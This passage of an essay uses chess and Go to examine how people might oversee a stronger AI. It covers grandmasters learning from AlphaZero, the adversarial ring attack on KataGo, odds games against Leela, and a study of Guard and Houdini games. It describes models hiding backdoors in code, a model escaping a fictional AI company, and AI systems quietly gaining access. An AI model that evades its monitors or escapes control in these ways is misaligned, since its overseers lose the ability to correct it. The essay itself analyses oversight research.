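- **Novelty.** They collected the network's responses to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the responses to AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

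About 17 of 1,000 candidates would remain. "Novel" here means only that an idea seldom shows up in human games, so a person may already have thought of it.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

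| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The study reports the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

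A larger problem is that every player was taught before solving the second set of puzzles. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player may start looking for strange moves in general. The study could have tested for this with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts before taking the same test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for unusual ideas, and they call their result a proof of concept.

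In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour worked because the advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight later on. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

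*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure. A grandmaster had correctly chosen a pawn advance in a position where White was a pawn down but had more space. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, this was acceptable because the rook would be badly placed. An overseer with the same habits would have vetoed a good plan, even after seeing similar plans work.

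### Playing better and catching mistakes

Choosing a good move means rejecting some bad ones, so the fall in large errors among Go professionals is some evidence that their judgement improved. But a player can steer towards positions they understand and needs to find only one good move there, while an overseer has to assess a move somebody else chose, perhaps in a position the overseer would never have entered. In the final test of the AlphaZero experiment, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but picked another, so they had seen that the move was possible but couldn't tell that it was best.

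*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) suggests that playing strength and the ability to catch mistakes can move in opposite directions. The study followed about 20,000 chess players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989, so the study could compare players with and without access. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the difference disappeared once Soviet players could get them.

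The average gain from access was about 11 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516. This average covers everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer, so those who did probably gained more. Only players weaker than the available machines benefited. They also improved more with White than with Black, which supports the explanation that the gains came from playing the computers, because people usually took White against the early machines.

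Yet players with access to chess computers became worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to a lack of practice, because a computer plays consistently, while a tired human training partner sometimes overlooks something obvious. In *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance?*, their summary of the study for a general audience, they say the players were less able both to recognise human errors and to take advantage of them. Tournament records can't fully separate the two, since a player may notice a blunder and still fail to punish it.

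The finding is about human blunders. The players may also have become better at spotting a computer's typical mistakes, but a superhuman engine would make very few for them to practise on. An overseer who learns mainly from a system's good decisions could similarly gain a better sense of what to do but little experience of the system going wrong.

Professionals may also be getting less practice at judging moves without an engine. They used to replay games together and argue about where the mistakes were. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that such discussion "became almost meaningless" after the programs came out, because players can find the mistake at once from a drop in the engine's estimated win rate. He also said that engine training has been a great help. But in the old discussions, players had to judge moves themselves before anyone knew the answer, as someone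 overseeing a stronger strategist would have to.

Another weakness of all the measures of move quality is that they use engines to score players who learned from engines. Choi and colleagues scored moves with Leela Zero, the program the South Korean team had trained with. If Leela Zero misjudged some type of position and the players copied its judgement, their scores would go up. Shin and colleagues used a different engine, KataGo, but it also learned through self-play, and engines with similar training can share errors. In the AlphaZero study, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

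Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. Young professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rankings and other differences, Choi and colleagues found that younger players' chance of winning had risen by 2.4 percentage points, and that better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of the increase. So at least some of what they learned helped them beat other people. But if both players have learned the same mistake from an engine, neither is likely to punish it, and the result won't reveal it.

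## Flaws in KataGo that amateurs can exploit

A program that searches for an engine's mistakes may find some that ordinary games don't reveal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such a program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength, yet a novice on the research team easily beat the program.

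### Training against a fixed copy of KataGo

An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat a particular opponent by exploiting its errors. Wang and colleagues trained one against KataGo, using much the same method as KataGo's developers but with two main changes. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

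The second change was to the adversary's search. An engine normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's. The researchers could give that network any position and read its output, but the attack did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. The predictions underestimated KataGo because they left out its search, but they were accurate enough for the attack to work.

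The adversary started from random settings, partly to encourage it to explore odd strategies. A random player loses every game against KataGo, so the researchers began with early, weak versions and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search from one visit (no search) to 131,072 visits per move. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions the engine examines before each move.

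Training the strongest adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a data-centre chip, or just under 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The researchers tracked this because a better engine trained with more computing than KataGo could also beat it without revealing a particular flaw.

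### The pass attack

The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules for these games, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and its corner was enough to win.

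The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. Some people suspected that KataGo was just following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its features for human-style play, and that it had trained under rules like those used in these games. But the attack is much weaker when KataGo looks ahead. When KataGo searched with eight visits a move, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search. To win 88%, it needed a slower search that also simulated KataGo's search.

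The researchers then added a handwritten rule that let KataGo pass only when its remaining moves were all inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. However, the patch created a new weakness in standoffs, where whoever moves first in part of the board loses stones. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to make the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original.

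### Capturing a ring

When the researchers trained against the patched KataGo, they also found a much more serious flaw. Players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on LessWrong, explains how a person can carry out the attack:

1. The attacker builds a small group inside KataGo's area, with just enough enclosed space to be safe from capture.
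2. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside, so that it can't connect to the rest of KataGo's stones.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one by one, while KataGo often plays elsewhere instead of saving it.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout, and its results against the unpatched KataGo were as follows.

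| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. Searching further makes it harder to beat, but the adversary was probably still winning more than half its games when KataGo used ten million visits. With only 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate at that level runs from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer, which is too slow for most users.

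In the games KataGo lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### Why a ring looks safe

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post. KataGo's network processes the board in many layers, and each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count a large group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone.

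Suppose KataGo counts a group's liberties by going from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties to a running total. For a line of stones with six liberties, the count stops at six. But a ring has no end, so the count could go round again and reach 12, then 18, which would make a ring that is close to capture look safe.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks training rarely rewarded learning to do so, because large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. He was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right.

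The post questioned whether this explanation was complete, since KataGo can solve simpler problems where a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this suggests the ring itself is the cause. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network when they compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The network's responses were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26.

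In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another shortcut that fails when a group of stones loops back on itself. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who controls the four points diagonally next to it. People also misjudge eyes in ring-shaped groups at first, but Wu says they usually understand quickly once somebody explains the exception, while a network needs many more examples.

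### Other engines and human attackers

The adversary did much worse against engines it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other engines' moves.

Even these low win rates are evidence that the engines share a flaw. One of the researchers pointed out in the LessWrong comments that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the 250 best players. The adversary is far weaker than that at ordinary Go, and it beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by capturing a ring of stones.

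A person who understood the idea did far better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. The LessWrong post estimates that he was a 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results:

- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on the Go server KGS. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win.
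- He beat the same bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.
- He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move.
- He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Other people later used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. So the flaw is common among engines of this design, and a strong amateur can apply the idea to new positions without memorising a sequence of moves.

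### The novice who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He also played the pass adversary twice and won by more than 250 points both times. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers expect it would have lost anyway, since the attack didn't transfer well even between some versions of KataGo. They also ran the adversary on the KGS Go server for a month, where other novices beat it.

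The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and any professional would beat the novice. Playing strength is therefore not transitive. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who beats KataGo can still lose to someone KataGo would beat.

Elo ratings can't represent such a circle because they place all players on a single scale. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at just 512 visits would be rated about 4500. The best human at the time was rated 3845. That would put the adversary above 5100, more than 1,200 points above the best human, yet a novice won both his games against it.

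Earlier theoretical work suggested that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A become rarer as players get stronger. If so, self-play would be a good way to remove weaknesses. But the adversary that beats KataGo is otherwise a poor Go player, so strong self-play seldom produces games like its own.

### Three attempts to fix the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked, since the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against KataGo's newer networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

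*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attacks against each. The second defence was repeated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

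| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Starting from ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated adversarial training | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
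| | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website.)

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

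Repeated training worked well against attacks the defender had already met. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few per cent of games, so it had not forgotten old defences as it learned new ones. One LessWrong commenter had imagined that it might, with KataGo learning to avoid rings in one corner, losing to rings in another, and then forgetting the first lesson. But what the defenders learned didn't carry over to new kinds of ring, even though the rings look much the same to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against.

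The separately trained attacker shows that a small change can be enough. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes how it used bamboo joints, shapes made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The attacker got the defender to build a large ring containing these joints, then threatened to split them. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, but the attacker rarely won once the defender searched 4,096 positions a move.

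Researchers built a Go engine on a vision transformer to test whether the flaw came from networks that mostly pass information between neighbouring points. The engine played at about the level of top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary retrained against it. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

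This counts against part of Wu's explanation, since a network without that restriction had the same flaw. But that network could have learned the same faulty shortcut if rings were just as rare in its training games. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. Another team combined both types of network in *ResTNet* (2024) and substantially reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from about 70%, although Tseng and colleagues say that design is still vulnerable.

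The defences did increase the computing needed to attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the repeated training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore produce a robust engine, but someone would have to find those attacks first.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

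KataGo has continued to improve. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and in April 2026 the KataGo training site announced a very strong new network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has also released a transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

None of this shows that rings are no longer a problem. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a network can earn a high rating without facing an opponent that attacks rings. According to the site, the games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but those networks are all related. The vision transformer's losses are also a reason not to assume that a change of network has solved the problem.

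Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because of added examples, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. Fights around a ring can differ in how many liberties there are, which liberties both sides share, how large the eyes are and how many groups are involved. He expects the network to still evaluate some combinations incorrectly.

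The remaining flaws have probably become harder for a person to exploit. Pelrine copied one of the new attacks against the December 2023 network when it wasn't searching. *Adversarial policies in Go* says that the attack is difficult for people to learn and needs more precision when the engine searches further. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks, including one on the vision transformer. The networks they attacked date from May 2024 or earlier, so these results can't show how often a person or a newly trained adversary would beat KataGo's 2026 networks.

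### Who noticed the flaw first

These games are the clearest case of people seeing a mistake that a superhuman engine misses. The LessWrong post describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak human player could easily win. A player who knows about the attack can count the ring's liberties and see the danger while KataGo's estimated win rate is still above 99%. Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack.

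But people needed a machine search to find the attack. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. A person would seldom encounter the cyclic flaw by chance. If endangered large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, someone who plays one game a day would wait more than two and a half years on average to see one, and might not notice that the engine had misjudged it.

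People had noticed related weaknesses earlier. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points to user reports of positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that the opponent could capture a large group on the next move. Engines had also mishandled ladders, a simple chasing tactic, and a complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, but developers had largely fixed both problems. Some players had beaten bots by repeating the key moves of a game the bot had already lost. Wang and colleagues began their project after one of them, Michael Dennis, devised a position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

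People could find individual errors, but the researchers believe their attack was the first to beat top engines consistently without replaying known sequences. Once they published it, other players learned it quickly. People may be much better at understanding and using a stronger planner's flaw than at discovering it.

The search also needed conditions that an overseer may not have. The adversary played about a million games against an opponent that never changed, and the rules determined who won each one. An AI system may change between tests, and an overseer may not notice when it has successfully deceived them. Still, the adversary didn't need to be good at Go, so a weaker system might be able to search for a stronger one's mistakes.

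### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The LessWrong post argues that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. It holds that only the result of a match counts, no matter where the winner's ideas came from. Chess players have long used computers to prepare for particular opponents, and nobody credits the computer with the win.

A critic in the comments replied that people were only carrying out a strategy that an expensive training run had discovered. The critic argued that if someone could question a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, it would be debatable who had really won. The author answered that nobody can memorise every possible game, so Pelrine had to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it. The author also doubted that a weak player could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play this way.

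The two sides use different standards. If "superhuman" means beating the best humans in ordinary play, KataGo still qualifies. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger. The size of KataGo's lead is less certain, because Wang and colleagues extrapolated it by assuming that strength is transitive, and their own adversary is a counterexample. This probably matters little when all the players play ordinary Go.

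Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard, which KataGo does not meet: an engine is "human robust" if nobody can trick it into a losing blunder that a human would avoid.

### Relying on the engine's evaluation

An overseer who relied on KataGo's win rate during a ring attack would see a near-certain win until it was usually too late to save the ring. AlphaGo's estimate was similarly late to fall in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but another engine could have warned of that mistake. Other engines would help much less with rings. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions, and all three badly misjudged them, so their agreement with KataGo would offer little reassurance.

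The overseer could count the liberties and overrule the engine, but they would have to trust their own judgement. Someone who remembers that many people mistook AlphaGo's move 37 for an error could easily dismiss a correct suspicion that the engine has misjudged a ring of stones.

They could settle the matter by taking the attacker's side and playing on against the engine from a copy of the position. If they capture the ring, they have shown that the engine's evaluation was wrong without having to explain why. This test harms nobody in Go, but an overseer who suspects a flaw in an AI system's plan for a company or a power grid would need a realistic simulation, or would have to try the plan on something small enough that losing it would be acceptable.

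## How the size of the skill gap changes the prospects for oversight

A player who knows of no flaw in an engine can still have a chance against it by starting ahead. In chess, the engine can give odds by starting without a knight, a rook or even its queen. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones before the engine's first move. The head start that makes the result even measures the gap in strength without comparing ratings from separate human and engine lists.

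### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Volunteers run versions of Leela on Lichess that specialise in playing at a disadvantage. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will reply well, so when it is losing it has little reason to choose positions where people tend to make mistakes. The specialised networks learn to make the game difficult for their opponents. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* believes these networks are trained against Maia, the network that imitates human players.

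This training changed the results within a year. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara comfortably beat a version with an ordinary network in March 2024, and Awonder Liang lost clearly to a specialised one that December. In the games with three minutes a player plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%. By the Elo formula, those scores differ by about 430 points, though they come from only 16 games. An overseer who measures a safe margin against one version of a system can't assume that the margin will be enough against the next.

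| Engine starts without | Time for the human | Human player | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Navara, March 2024 | 75% of 6 games |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Liang, December 2024 | 20% of 10 |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 6% of 9 |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 17% of 18 |
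| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 56% of 8 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 32% of 14 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 29% of 31 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 59% of 34 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated above 3000 in Lichess bullet, 2024–2025 | 19% of 446 |

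Most of these figures come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, so they are the project's own counts. Lenderman's come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

Thinking time matters as much as the missing piece. Benjamin, rated 2473, won his match with an hour on his clock, while Caruana, then second in the world, managed only one draw in nine games with three minutes. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Leela spent only about a second on each move against Benjamin, and it played more strongly when the operators let it search 50% more positions after the first day. Eight games are too few to show whether the longer search was the reason.

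In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman used games at rook odds to estimate how much extra thinking time helps human players. He put Leela's performance rating (the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual one) at 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games, a difference of nearly 600 points. But Leela also performs better against stronger opponents, because it allows early draws that weaker players are happy to accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. That is close to the usual estimate of how much better people play in slow games than in blitz, so extra time may help no more at odds than it does in normal games.

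Kaufman estimates that in slow games against Leela, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. With equal material, a player rated 2400 would expect to score about one point in a thousand games against an engine rated 3600. The comparison is loose, since the two ratings come from different pools and Leela was playing quickly on a home computer, but it gives some idea of how large a skill gap one extra piece and enough time can make up for. With an extra queen, the break-even rating also depends on the time limit. A post in the thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* puts it at about 2350 in blitz and 2550 with one minute plus one second a move. With one minute and no added time, only someone of Nakamura's strength might break even.

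People can misjudge how much a head start will help. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura, who had lost 14–2 at knight odds, expected an extra rook to help more than it did. He lost the rook-odds match 9.5–4.5. Kaufman argues that the usual values of five pawns for a rook and three for a knight apply to endgames, and that at the start of a game a missing rook is worth about four pawns if a missing knight is worth three.

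The Jerusalem players also had to play very well to keep their lead. No one won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's scale, and some lost with over 90%. Leela gradually reduced its deficit until a serious mistake by the human made the game close, then usually won through smaller mistakes. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight and often steered for blocked positions, where the human could hardly make progress without giving back material. Only Xiong finished with more wins than losses. The players in these games all knew who had started ahead, so they could recognise an advantage more easily than they could keep it.

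### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took two stones from KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He lost the first game and then won twice, the last time by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. His win in the second game was the first by a professional in an official game against KataGo, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports. (Nobody had used a ring attack in an official match.)

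A two-stone handicap is worth roughly 17 to 19 points. With that handicap, Shin had a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game by one engine's estimate, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He had lost the first game with the same handicap. The estimate assumed that the two players were equally strong, so it greatly overstated his chances against a stronger opponent.

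Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how he used his head start in the second game. He chose the Flying Dagger opening, which settles a large part of the board early and so gave KataGo fewer chances to catch up. At one point in the middle game he thought he was going to lose. The worry had some basis, since his win rate had shifted during the fighting, but he won by 4.5 points.

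According to the same report, when KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a professional assumes the engine has already worked out the consequences and avoids the fight. This protects a lead, but it also means that some of KataGo's mistakes go unpunished.

Professionals do much worse in casual games. According to Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of games in which it gives professionals two stones and each side has a minute a move. An earlier version won 30 of 34 such games and beat Ke Jie in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. Shin is stronger than most of those players and had prize money to play for, so time explains only part of the difference. Nobody knows how many stones a person would need against perfect play. A poster in *Code Name* (2026), a forum thread on handicap matches,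 recalls the twentieth-century master Go Seigen saying that the result would be uncertain if he took two stones against God, but that he would be fairly sure of winning with three.

### What a head start would be in oversight

For an AI system, a missing piece could be a lack of internet access, money, computing power or permission to act without approval. Extra time on the human's clock is like a delay before the system's proposal is carried out. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares odds chess to AI control, the attempt to restrict and monitor AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they try. Its author mostly agrees with supporters of control about whether an AI near human level could escape, but is sceptical for other reasons, and so doubts that the games settle much.

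The pieces an engine has left may matter more to an overseer than the size of its handicap. One commenter on that post, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, repeatedly lost to Leela at queen odds. When Leela played without its bishops and knights, they won after about ten attempts by exchanging pieces whenever they could. Near the end, Leela had so few moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. They expected to lose if Leela was instead missing its queen and one knight, which is also a 12-pawn handicap by the usual count but leaves Leela two more pieces. This suggests that restrictions help a weak overseer most when they reduce the system's options for its next move. The overseer still has to be careful, because another player reported that Leela had forced a draw a couple of times when they got lazy near the end.

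Chess has no good equivalent to an overseer's power to stop the system. A player who is a rook ahead can't end the game and claim the win. The closest thing is a draw by repetition, which a player can usually get against Leela when it is far behind. An overseer who can shut a system down and keep what they have may not need to outplay it. But they have to act while they are still ahead, and against Leela the lead usually shrinks over many moves before anything obvious goes wrong.

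Restricting an AI system differs from handicapping Leela in two other ways. Leela's opponent gives up nothing by handicapping it, while an AI system without tools or permissions is less useful, so its overseers will be tempted to relax the restrictions. A chess player can also count the pieces at any moment, whereas an AI system might gain access or resources without its overseer noticing, or persuade somebody to grant them.

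### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how the skill gap affects oversight. In their framework, a Guard oversees a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to evade that oversight. They had AI models play both roles against each other, then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role.

They assume that skill in either role depends on a model's general ability g as follows:

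skill = E₁ if g is at most g₁,

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,

skill = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

The measure of general ability was Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by people's choices between their answers. Below g₁, the model can't play the game properly, so small improvements in general ability don't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

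Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a version of Nim. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is sure to win, because the opponent must then say 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of these. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad, those of mid-range models improved with the models' general ability, and those of the best models already used the winning strategy and could not improve. Some weaker models did not fit the curve, perhaps because general ability was measured by people's votes, which also reward pleasant answers.

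At the upper plateau, a gap in general ability no longer affects the result. Correspondence chess may be close to this plateau, since nobody won a game through play in the last completed world championship final.

The researchers then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
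|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses | The judge improves; the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Both improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a harmful change in a program and a Guard inspects it | Both improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model tries to escape from a fictional AI company | The Guard improves; the escaping model stays level | 9.4% |

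The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games. In an ordinary contest, the Elo formula gives a player 400 points behind an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%, and the Guards in Backdoor Code and Wargames do little better at the same gap. The attackers in Backdoor Code may also be less dangerous than the slope suggests, because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

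### Chains of overseers

The percentages in the table account for the possible use of a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the target is 400 points above the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If neither role has an advantage between equally able players, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time, so the chain does worse than the single step. If the game favours the Guard by 300 points between equally able players, a single step succeeds 36% of the time, a chain of two equal steps 41% and a chain of three 38%. A chain therefore helps only if the task is easier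 for the overseer than for an equally able opponent, and adding too many steps reduces the benefit.

The 400-point results are predictions rather than measured results from chains of overseers. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the measured ratings, assumed that no model had reached a plateau, and chose the best number of steps for each game. They also assumed that the steps are independent, but if the first overseer misses a hidden aim that the next model shares, the whole chain could fail. The models behaved deceptively because they were prompted to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

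No people played as Guards. A human overseer might have a different slope, different thresholds or a much larger advantage in some tasks, so the percentages don't give a person's chance of controlling a stronger system. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena also isn't equivalent to a 400-point gap in chess.

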